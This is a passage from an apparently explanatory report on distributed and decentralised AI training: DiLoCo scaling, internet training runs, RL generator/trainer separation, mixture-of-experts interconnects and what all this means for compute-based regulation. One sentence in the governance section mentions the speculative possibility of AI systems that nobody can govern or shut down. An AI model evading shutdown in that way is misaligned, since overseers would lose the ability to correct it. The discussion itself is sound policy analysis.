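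This would be a serious objection to DiLoCo if it held in general, but the pretraining run seems to have gone unusually badly. Its loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the synchronous run's, while Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 for a model of the same size with eight groups. The longer merging interval probably explains little of the difference, because in other experiments on a small model, going from 30 to 120 steps between mergers raised the loss by less than 0.03. Acker and colleagues also took their settings from earlier research instead of tuning them for nanochat, which uses a different combination of optimisers.

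Douillard and colleagues repeated the test with their 5-billion-parameter models and did not see a collapse. After the same further training, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 35.4 in school mathematics and the data-parallel model 23.8. In programming they were almost equal, at 22.6 and 22.0. On MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test, the DiLoCo model trailed by 18.6 to 21.4. The differences go in both directions, which suggests a good deal of noise, but the DiLoCo version trained with simulated failures also trailed on MMLU-Pro, at 18.3. The nanochat result therefore looks more like a consequence of poor tuning than a general flaw in DiLoCo. It also shows that a model with modestly worse loss can be much less useful.

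### What happens with many groups?

DiLoCo's clearest weakness is that quality falls as the number of groups rises. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested up to 128 groups, compared with 16 to 20 in earlier work. They also tried to improve the merging step with methods developed for combining several specialised models into one.

The best of these methods evens out the update before the outer optimiser applies it. The average change to a matrix of parameters is usually very large in a few directions and small in many. The method sets every direction to the average strength. Most of the benefit comes from weakening the strongest directions. Horoi and colleagues call DiLoCo with this change IsoLoCo. The table gives the loss relative to data parallelism with the same amount of computation.

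| Groups | DiLoCo, 178 million parameters | IsoLoCo, 178 million | DiLoCo, 512 million | IsoLoCo, 512 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0% | −1.0% | +0.2% | −1.5% |
| 8 | +2.4% | +0.3% | +1.6% | −0.9% |
| 32 | +6.8% | +3.9% | +5.1% | +1.6% |
| 64 | +10.9% | +6.3% | +8.7% | +3.2% |
| 128 | +16.5% | +9.7% | not tested | not tested |

If the trend between the two data-parallel models holds, a synchronous run would need only about a thirtieth of the computation to match the loss of a run with a 16.5% penalty. No gain in goodput could make up for that. Even IsoLoCo's 9.7% penalty would waste most of the machine's work.

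The set-up may exaggerate the problem, however. Horoi and colleagues kept the total batch fixed, so with 128 groups, each group of the smaller model processed only two sequences of text per step. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch grows with about the cube root of the number of groups, which would make it about five times as large for 128 groups as for one. The penalty also shrinks as the model grows. For IsoLoCo with 64 groups, it halved between 178 million and 512 million parameters.

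Google's researchers ran into the same problem with 16 groups. They found that the changes different groups make to the model are almost at right angles to one another, so they partly cancel when the syncer averages them. The average of M changes is only 1/√M times as long as each one, or a quarter as long for 16 groups. Decoupled DiLoCo therefore averages the lengths and directions separately and then combines the two. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 groups, using this method for everything except the parameters that represent individual tokens raised the text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the image score from 28.2 to 33.6. With eight groups, the image score was still higher, at 37.6.

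More training data also seems to help. After 26 billion tokens, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with eight groups scored 54.4 on text, slightly below the 55.1 reached with data parallelism. After 1.3 trillion tokens, it scored 64.9, slightly above the 64.5 for data parallelism. Frontier models train on far more text than this, so the short tests may understate how well DiLoCo would work in practice.

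### How far the evidence is from a frontier run

The largest run in Google's failure tests trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Grok 4's training run used nearly 17,000 times as much compute. The 10-billion-parameter models that Charles and colleagues trained took 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP each, about 40,000 times less than Grok 4.

How much this gap matters depends on how many groups a developer needs. By Google's rule of thumb, a machine keeps a goodput of 88% if no group has more than 150,000 chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on all the chips at Colossus 2 would need four groups. If the chips were as reliable as those in Meta's larger cluster, each group could have about 500,000 chips, and the site would need only one or two groups. The evidence for DiLoCo is strongest for such small numbers of groups, with penalties of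 a fraction of a per cent or none.

The yottaFLOP/s machine with 57 million chips would need about 380 groups, or 110 with the more reliable chips, unless it could recover from failures much faster. Researchers have tried about a hundred groups only on a model with 178 million parameters, and the loss of quality was severe. That loss would have to keep shrinking as models grew several thousand times larger, and the results for four groups at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters give some reason to doubt that it will.

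## How far can training spread over the ordinary internet?

Google owns all of its groups of chips, but several start-ups train models on machines that belong to many different owners, joined by ordinary internet links. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish this from training by one company across several sites, which companies probably do because they are short of power. People who organise internet training mostly want open-source models or hope to keep AI from being concentrated in a few hands. They have to work with mixed hardware, slow connections and participants who may leave at any moment.

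### Slow links, small memories and strangers

A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary data parallelism at this speed would take 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, because each of the 235,000 gradient exchanges would last about eight days. Even a 10-gigabit connection can send only about 600 million 16-bit numbers per second, while Microsoft's fibre network can carry up to 40,000 times as much.

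Memory is the next obstacle, because DiLoCo requires every group to have enough for the whole model. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 8.6 billion parameters takes up 17 GB, and the gradients and the optimiser's running totals need several times more. A good gaming card has 24 or 32 GB. For Covenant-72B, the largest internet run known to have finished, each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that renting these costs about $50 an hour, and argues that almost nobody can join on those terms.

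Strangers may also send faulty or malicious updates. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, opened a 15-billion-parameter run to the public in June 2025, and the run failed almost immediately because of overload and attacks.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one defence. A program called a validator applies a participant's update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on small samples of the text assigned to that participant and of other text. The score is negative if the update helps more with the other text, because the participant probably did not train on the assigned text and may have copied someone else's work. The system also rescales the updates so that no unusually large one can dominate the average.

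### Sending fewer numbers

Covenant-72B used a variant of DiLoCo called SparseLoCo, in which participants exchange compressed updates every 30 steps. They divide each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and send only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, which shrinks a block from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896, a factor of 146. Participants keep a record of what they left out and add most of it to their next update, so small changes in a consistent direction can add up until they are large enough to send.

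Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. These figures are inconsistent. A compressed update for the whole model is about 2 GB, and each participant had to download up to 19 of them, which would take ten minutes at that speed. The 70 seconds would be consistent with a limit of 500 mega*bytes* per second, which is eight times faster and well beyond most home connections.

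### Splitting the model

The company Pluralis uses pipeline parallelism instead, so each machine holds only a few of the model's layers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes training the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B this way. The model was split into seven stages, and several machines held copies of each stage. If one machine dropped out, the software sent the next piece of work to another machine with the same layers.

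Every stage has to pass its results to the next, which is difficult over slow connections. Pluralis-8B represents each token between layers with 5,120 numbers, so a sequence of 4,096 tokens takes 335 megabits at 16 bits per number. Pluralis allowed connections as slow as 200 megabits per second, which would take 1.7 seconds to send each sequence from one stage to the next. Pluralis therefore restricted these results to a small set of directions, which cut the data a hundredfold. Copies of the same stage also become different as they train, so every 20 steps they average a random 5% of their parameters in the background.

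Pipeline parallelism suits large models better than small ones. As Epoch AI explains, doubling the width of a model doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the arithmetic, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

### The largest runs so far

The table lists the main pretraining runs. Where the organisers don't report computation, the table uses the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The Pluralis-13B entry comes from *What is Agora?* by Pluralis.

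| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 at once, by invitation |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | By invitation |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2025–26) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 17 at once on average, at least 70 in all |
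| Pluralis-8B (May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 | About 60 outside machines at once, 330 in all |
| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos, 2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | None from outside; 48 rented chips |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10^21 | Not stated |

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that internet training can produce a sound model. It scored 67.1% on the knowledge test MMLU. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, and it had better training data than was common when LLaMA-2 came out in 2023. Consilience used more than half as much computation as Covenant-72B but scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as guessing. Nous Research has since moved on from that run and now describes it mainly as a proof that the method works (*The Next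 Phase of Psyche*).

All these runs are tiny by frontier standards. Covenant-72B used perhaps 160 chips at a time, while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands (Clark 2026, *ImportAI 449*).

Pluralis-8B had more participants but much less computing power. Its machines had a combined peak of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, equal to 40 H100 chips. They processed text 63% as efficiently as chips in a data centre, so about 25 H100s in one data centre could have done the run in the same 40 days. Pluralis itself supplied 44 of the machines, including all those that held the first and last stages.

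The training loss stayed close to that of a conventional run, even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training tolerated tenfold differences in speed between machines. It got worse only when fewer than about 85% of them took part in the averaging.

Parameter counts can be a misleading measure of progress. Orion-100B processed about 9,000 tokens per second for two days. At that speed, it would take seven years to process 2 trillion tokens, the amount suitable for its size under the Chinchilla rule. 0G Labs (2026) claims an earlier record with a 107-billion-parameter model from July 2025, but its announcement does not give the number of training tokens. In *Bittensor This Week*, Victor mentions a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on only four machines.

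Splitting the model, as Orion does, makes it cheaper to join a training run, but not necessarily cheaper to train the model. Cruz also argues that Orion's approach is cheaper, because 16 A100 chips rent for $20 an hour, compared with $50 for Covenant's eight B200s. However, the B200s have roughly four times the combined peak speed, so the same amount of arithmetic costs less on them.

### Models that only look like internet runs

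The same groups have released other models that provide little evidence about pretraining over the internet. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines, but only for reinforcement learning on an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, also started from an existing model, and Prime Intellect trained it centrally.

Nous Research's Hermes 4.3 is a similar case. The company took a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance and trained it further on Psyche, its internet training network, using 24 machines or groups of machines in various data centres. It also did the same training conventionally and found that the Psyche version scored slightly better (*Introducing Hermes 4.3*). ByteDance had already done the pretraining, so the comparison covers only the later training.

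Teutonic-I, marketed as a 10-billion-parameter model, came out of a contest. Each competitor tried to improve the current best model on their own hardware, and the winner's version became the next starting point. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the lead changed hands 203 times in 70 days. The model scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, although nobody has reproduced the result. The contest avoided the main difficulty of internet training because competitors never had to exchange gradients, but it wasted the work of everyone who lost.

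### Can internet training catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The largest such run still used about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. If internet runs kept growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs grew fivefold, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

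Ege Erdil, a co-author of the study of data movement, thinks the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI is more optimistic about the technology. It estimates that stronger compression would allow runs with 64 times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, and that continuing to train during data exchanges would allow four times more again. The resulting run would use about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a thirtieth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

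Having many participants also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI infers from experiments by Charles and colleagues that DiLoCo with eight groups needs 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training to reach the same result. If the penalty keeps growing at the same rate, 10,000 groups would need six times as much. Horoi and colleagues got poor results with 128 groups, so the penalty could be even larger.

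Epoch AI considers the supply of chips a bigger problem than bandwidth, and looked at two earlier projects to see how large a network of many owners might become:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is about 30 times the speed of Covenant's network with 20 participants. In 100 days it would do 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4's training run.
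- The Bitcoin network has equipment worth about $30 billion. Its machines are useless for training, but the same money would buy a gigawatt-scale AI site, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

The Bitcoin comparison is generous to internet training. Miners invest that much only because they are paid, and a training project would have to earn comparable sums from its models to attract the same investment.

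Epoch AI concluded that the rapid growth could last another three to six years, but that training over the internet probably won't reach the frontier this decade. Three to six years looks too long, because at 20-fold growth from Covenant-72B, runs would reach the Folding@home ceiling in about 15 months and the Bitcoin ceiling in three years.

So far in 2026, training runs over the internet have fallen short of the earlier trend of 20-fold growth a year. Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI announced in March, used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 had some 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than at the frontier. If the 20-fold trend had continued, there should by now be a run of more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but the largest documented run since March, Pluralis-8B, used about a hundredth of that. Two or three runs are a weak basis for a growth rate,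 but a much larger run would probably be known, because organisers need publicity to attract participants.

A lack of volunteers doesn't fully explain the shortfall. People tried to join Pluralis-8B from 612 internet addresses, but only 208 of those addresses ever got in, mostly because Pluralis had limited the run to 60 outside machines at a time.

Organisation has been a problem too. Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency. In April it left, accusing a co-founder of controlling a network that was supposed to have no one in charge, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). Later that month, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans by SN3, one part of the network, for a model more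 than ten times the size of Covenant-72B. In August, SN3 delivered Teutonic-I, which has 8.6 billion parameters. The starting point for a 110-billion-parameter successor is a set of random, untrained parameters (greyAll, *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*).

### What it means for rules based on computing power

Some AI rules apply only above a certain amount of training computation. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Kryś and colleagues explain that large clusters suit this kind of regulation because governments can find them and measure their capacity, a few companies own most of them, and people can be denied access to them.

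Epoch AI warns that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier. If thousands of scattered computers could train a frontier model, regulators who watch only large data centres would miss it. Kryś and colleagues expect that a wider range of people will be able to produce models, though perhaps not frontier ones, and think that cloud companies will need to vet their customers more carefully. They also raise the more speculative possibility of AI systems that nobody can govern or shut down.

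Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough chips for frontier training, even if those chips are spread over many sites. Governments can follow large chip purchases, and cloud companies know who rents a lot of capacity. Most of this argument concerns companies with several data centres, but part of it also applies to training over the internet, because a frontier run needs an enormous number of chips wherever they are.

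For frontier models, the evidence favours Heim and Pilz. The thousandfold gap has not narrowed in the past year, and the known internet runs have been public. Pluralis showed the progress of its run on a public website, decided which machines could join and could exclude them later, so a regulator would have known whom to contact.

The case is weaker for models below the frontier. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the training compute needed to reach the EU threshold, but a network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could reach it in about seven weeks. Better algorithms could also let internet runs produce more capable models without getting larger. Whether that is a danger or a benefit is partly a political question. Clark points out that distributed training could shift power from a few companies to a larger federation, and Kryś and colleagues leave open how to weigh that against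 the spread of dangerous capabilities.

Transformer adds that training could become harder to track as reinforcement learning makes up more of development, because it needs less communication between chips than pretraining does.

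## How much of frontier development still needs one tightly connected machine?

Several uses of AI chips need less communication than pretraining. They include reinforcement learning, generating training text with existing models (synthetic data), running experiments and serving users. The table shows what the copies of a model have to exchange in each use.

| Use | Exchange between copies of the model | What has to be tightly connected |
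|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The whole gradient at every step | All chips in the run, or several sites with very fast links |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | The whole gradient at every step | A smaller group of chips |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | None, but each copy regularly receives new parameters | The chips that hold one copy |
| Generating synthetic data | None | The chips that hold one copy |
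| Experiments | None between experiments | The chips in one experiment |
| Serving users | None | The chips that hold one copy |

### How developers divide their compute

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27% went to serving paying customers and about 7% to free access to Claude. That leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use, which Anthropic does not break down. A year earlier, serving accounted for at most 44%.

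OpenAI, by contrast, divided its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

The training runs that produce released models use a minority of R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of these runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies. They estimated the number of operations used to train each released model, divided it by a realistic chip speed to get chip-hours, and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

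| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. Final runs include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so pretraining alone takes an even smaller share.

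These percentages are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's training cost comes from one video model, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, its share would be about 12%. Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The percentages also measure money, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. Some of the unreleased models may have needed large machines too.

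No developer publishes how it divides a final run between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that spending on reinforcement learning was generally small compared with pretraining. It later reported that the labs were focusing on increasing that spending, and that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a future 10 GW cluster to go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

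OpenAI's final training runs cost about $500 million in 2024, or about 7% of its $6.8 billion in compute spending. That total includes Epoch AI's estimate of $1.8 billion for serving models, but not what Microsoft spent serving OpenAI's models in its own products. If Anthropic divides its R&D like the three companies in the table, final runs take 6–15% of its compute.

A small share of a year's compute can still require a very large machine, because a developer may use it all at once. Suppose that final runs took 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, or 5% of its total. A single three-month run using all of that would occupy 20% of the company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million. The run would therefore need about 350,000 H100-equivalents, or 70% of the capacity of Anthropic's largest campus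 at the time.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, describe how developers usually separate the chips that make attempts from those that update the model. One round goes like this:

1. Many groups of chips, the generators, each hold a complete copy of the model. They receive tasks, such as bugs to fix, and make several attempts at each.
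2. A program scores every attempt, for example by running tests on the code.
3. The generators send the attempts and scores to a smaller group of chips, the trainer.
4. The trainer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely.
5. The trainer sends the new parameters to the generators.

In GRPO, a widely used method, the trainer rates each attempt against the others at the same task:

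advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts succeed, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.7 and each failure −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attempts provide no training signal.

The generators never need one another's results, so they can be in different countries. The attempts they send back are small, with even a 100,000-token attempt taking up less than a megabyte as text. Most of the traffic comes from sending the model to the generators, because a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Sending that over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes.

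But the trainer can send much less, because few of the generators' numbers change in any one step. More than 99% of the numbers in the trainer's precise 32-bit copy of the model change at each step, but the generators use a version rounded to 16 bits. Near 0.5, neighbouring numbers in this format are 0.004 apart, so rounding usually hides a change of 0.00001 until enough such changes add up.

Hu and colleagues found that only about 0.6% of the 16-bit parameter values changed per step in a model with 30 billion parameters, and at most about 2% in models of up to 671 billion. Sending the generators only the new values and their positions cut the traffic by a factor of 60 to 100 after compression, and the generators could still rebuild the parameters exactly. The trainer's own chips still have to exchange whole gradients.

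Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a full-scale example. Cursor, which makes a code editor, further trained Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, on programming tasks. The job used AI chips in three regions, with generators in the United States and Europe. After every step, the trainer uploaded the changes to ordinary cloud storage and each cluster of generators downloaded them, so no generator needed a direct connection to the trainer.

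The changes came to a few gigabytes per step, a reduction of several hundredfold. This reduction was larger than the one Hu and colleagues achieved, probably because Cursor used 4-bit numbers in much of the model. Coarser numbers change less often, and in Hu and colleagues' tests only 0.07% of 8-bit numbers changed per step.

Separating the work also limited the effect of failures. Cursor reports many partial or full outages among the generators and the simulated coding environments, but none stopped the training job.

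The share of chips that can be far away depends on how much of the work is generation. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter in use, and training on it takes 6. But generation uses chips less efficiently because the model produces one token after another. If, for illustration, utilisation were 5% for generation and 30% for training, generation would need twice as much chip time (2/0.05 = 40, against 6/0.3 = 20), and two thirds of the chips could be anywhere. The trainer can also skip tasks on which all attempts got the same score, which would raise the generators' share.

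### The cost of stale parameters

Some attempts take much longer than others, and many chips would sit idle if the trainer waited for the slowest. *RollArt* (2025) notes that the generators would also sit idle while waiting for new parameters. Developers therefore run generation and training at the same time, but the trainer then learns from attempts by an older version of the model, which may differ from what the current version would do.

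In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how less frequent deliveries of new parameters affect training in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They varied the number of updates between deliveries, S, and the learning rate, η, which controls the size of each update. When S × η was too large, training became unstable and the model's scores then dropped suddenly. The highest safe learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S.

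Making deliveries less frequent helps little in a run at this limit. If the developer halves the frequency, the learning rate has to halve too, and the run probably needs about twice as many updates to make the same progress. The total number of deliveries then stays about the same, but training takes longer.

Results from other experiments differ on how much delay is harmful. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), a run with a lag of one version held a score of about 0.30. With a lag of eight, the score rose to 0.34 and then fell to 0.14 by step 449. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), standard GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model worked about equally well with 8 to 64 updates between deliveries and got worse only at 128, where a modified method was still stable. Different learning rates may explain part of the disagreement, since Song and colleagues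 found that the number of updates alone does not determine whether training is stable.

All these models are small, but Cursor's results suggest that developers can manage the problem at a trillion parameters. Cursor's generators switch to new parameters during an attempt, so the later tokens come from a newer version of the model. The model's scores improved throughout the run.

Distance adds almost nothing to the delay. A signal crosses the Atlantic in less than a tenth of a second, while a long programming task can take a generator many minutes.

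### Mixture-of-experts models need faster links

Pretraining, by contrast, has come to need tighter connections. Frontier developers have converged on mixture-of-experts models, according to NVIDIA. These models do less arithmetic per token but exchange more data. Each layer needs four transfers, because it sends tokens to their experts and collects the results in both the forward and backward passes.

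A recent run by the research organisation Open Athena shows how much the speed of the links matters. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters that uses 23 billion of them per token. Each layer sends each token to eight of 384 experts, and two more experts process every token.

Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 8.6 terabytes for the whole model. That is far more than one chip has, but it fits in a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, of which Open Athena counts on 64 working. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to other chips in its rack, but only 50 to chips in other racks.

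Open Athena first planned a model with 360 billion parameters. Each chip would have stored a slice of every layer and collected the other slices as needed. But experts made up 97% of that model, so the chips would have had to exchange a great many parameters. Leaving the experts in place and sending the tokens to them allowed a model about 50% larger. The developers also halved the traffic by compressing each token from 6,144 numbers to 3,072 before sending it.

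In an example from Wojdyla, each chip processes about 65,500 tokens per step. It sends eight copies of each token, at 6,144 bytes per copy, or 3.2 gigabytes per transfer. The table shows how long the transfers would take if the model had 60 such layers, with four transfers in each.

| | Within the rack | Between racks |
|---|---|---|
| One transfer | 3.6 milliseconds | 64 milliseconds |
| All 240 transfers in a step | 0.9 seconds | 15 seconds |

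At the 21.5% utilisation that Open Athena achieved, a step of this size takes about 17 seconds. Sending the tokens between racks could nearly double that time. Exchanging gradients between racks is much easier. If each rack holds one copy of the model, each chip must receive about 33 gigabytes once per step, which takes 0.7 seconds and can overlap with the calculations.

Spreading tokens over experts has drawbacks even within a rack. Open Athena gave each expert a fixed capacity, and when too many tokens were assigned to the same expert, that expert skipped the surplus. This affected 3.4% of assignments. Utilisation was 21.5%, lower than the 30% that Epoch AI assumes for large runs, though communication is only one possible reason.

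NVIDIA reports better results from its newer GB300 racks. Each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the other 71 in its rack, counting both directions, and the links to other racks are twice as fast as Open Athena's. The system reached 1,648 teraFLOP/s per chip (1 teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s) when training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on 256 chips, compared with 606 in earlier results with GB200 racks. Part of the gain came from better software, which made the GB300 racks 1.5 times as fast in six months.

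When NVIDIA increased the number of chips from 256 to 1,024, each chip kept 98.5% of its speed with the company's own software and 97% with two other programs. The larger system filled at least 14 racks, so adding racks slowed each chip very little.

NVIDIA sells these racks and has an interest in showing that training needs them. It did not test the same chips in smaller groups, which would have shown how much the 72-chip design contributes. The test used 1,024 chips, less than 1% of a frontier cluster, so it does not show that the speed would hold at full scale. But Open Athena, which buys its hardware, arrived at a similar design that keeps the experts inside a rack and uses slower links between racks.

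So the chips that share a layer need very fast links, but the machine as a whole can be more loosely connected. This can also hold for larger models. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 13 racks like Open Athena's. But the developer can give each rack a few complete layers, so that tokens still reach their experts without leaving the rack. The racks then pass results along a pipeline, and only the gradient exchange has to cross long distances, as in Epoch AI's 23-site design.

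### Why do companies still build gigawatt campuses?

Developers build large campuses partly out of technical need, since a large pretraining run is easiest on one campus and may occupy a substantial part of a developer's chips for months. But if most work needed a single machine, developers would concentrate their chips much more than they do. Anthropic's largest campus, in Indiana, had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI later estimated Anthropic's total at 1.2 million, so more than half was elsewhere. Anthropic also uses four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which would be very awkward to combine in one synchronous run.

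A single campus is also simpler to manage. The company needs fewer long links and permits, and it can move staff and spare parts quickly. It is less clear whether a large campus costs less per megawatt, since larger grid connections take longer to get and investors were willing to finance Anthropic's five smaller sites.

Serving customers does not require a large campus, since each copy of a model can answer questions on its own. But it makes a large campus less risky to build, because the owner can use or rent out the chips when no large training run needs them. xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models and then rented all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel the rental on 90 days' notice after the first few months of 2027. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool for training, research and serving, and has more customer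 demand than it can meet.

Developers probably build large, tightly connected campuses more to keep their options open than to meet any single technical requirement. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, when it cannot know which methods will work best by the time the chips arrive. OpenAI returned to improving its pretraining after about 18 months of relying on later stages of training. A company that had built only small, loosely connected sites in the meantime would have been poorly equipped for that change. A large campus with fast links can handle every use in the first table, and the developer can decide later how much of it to use as one machine.
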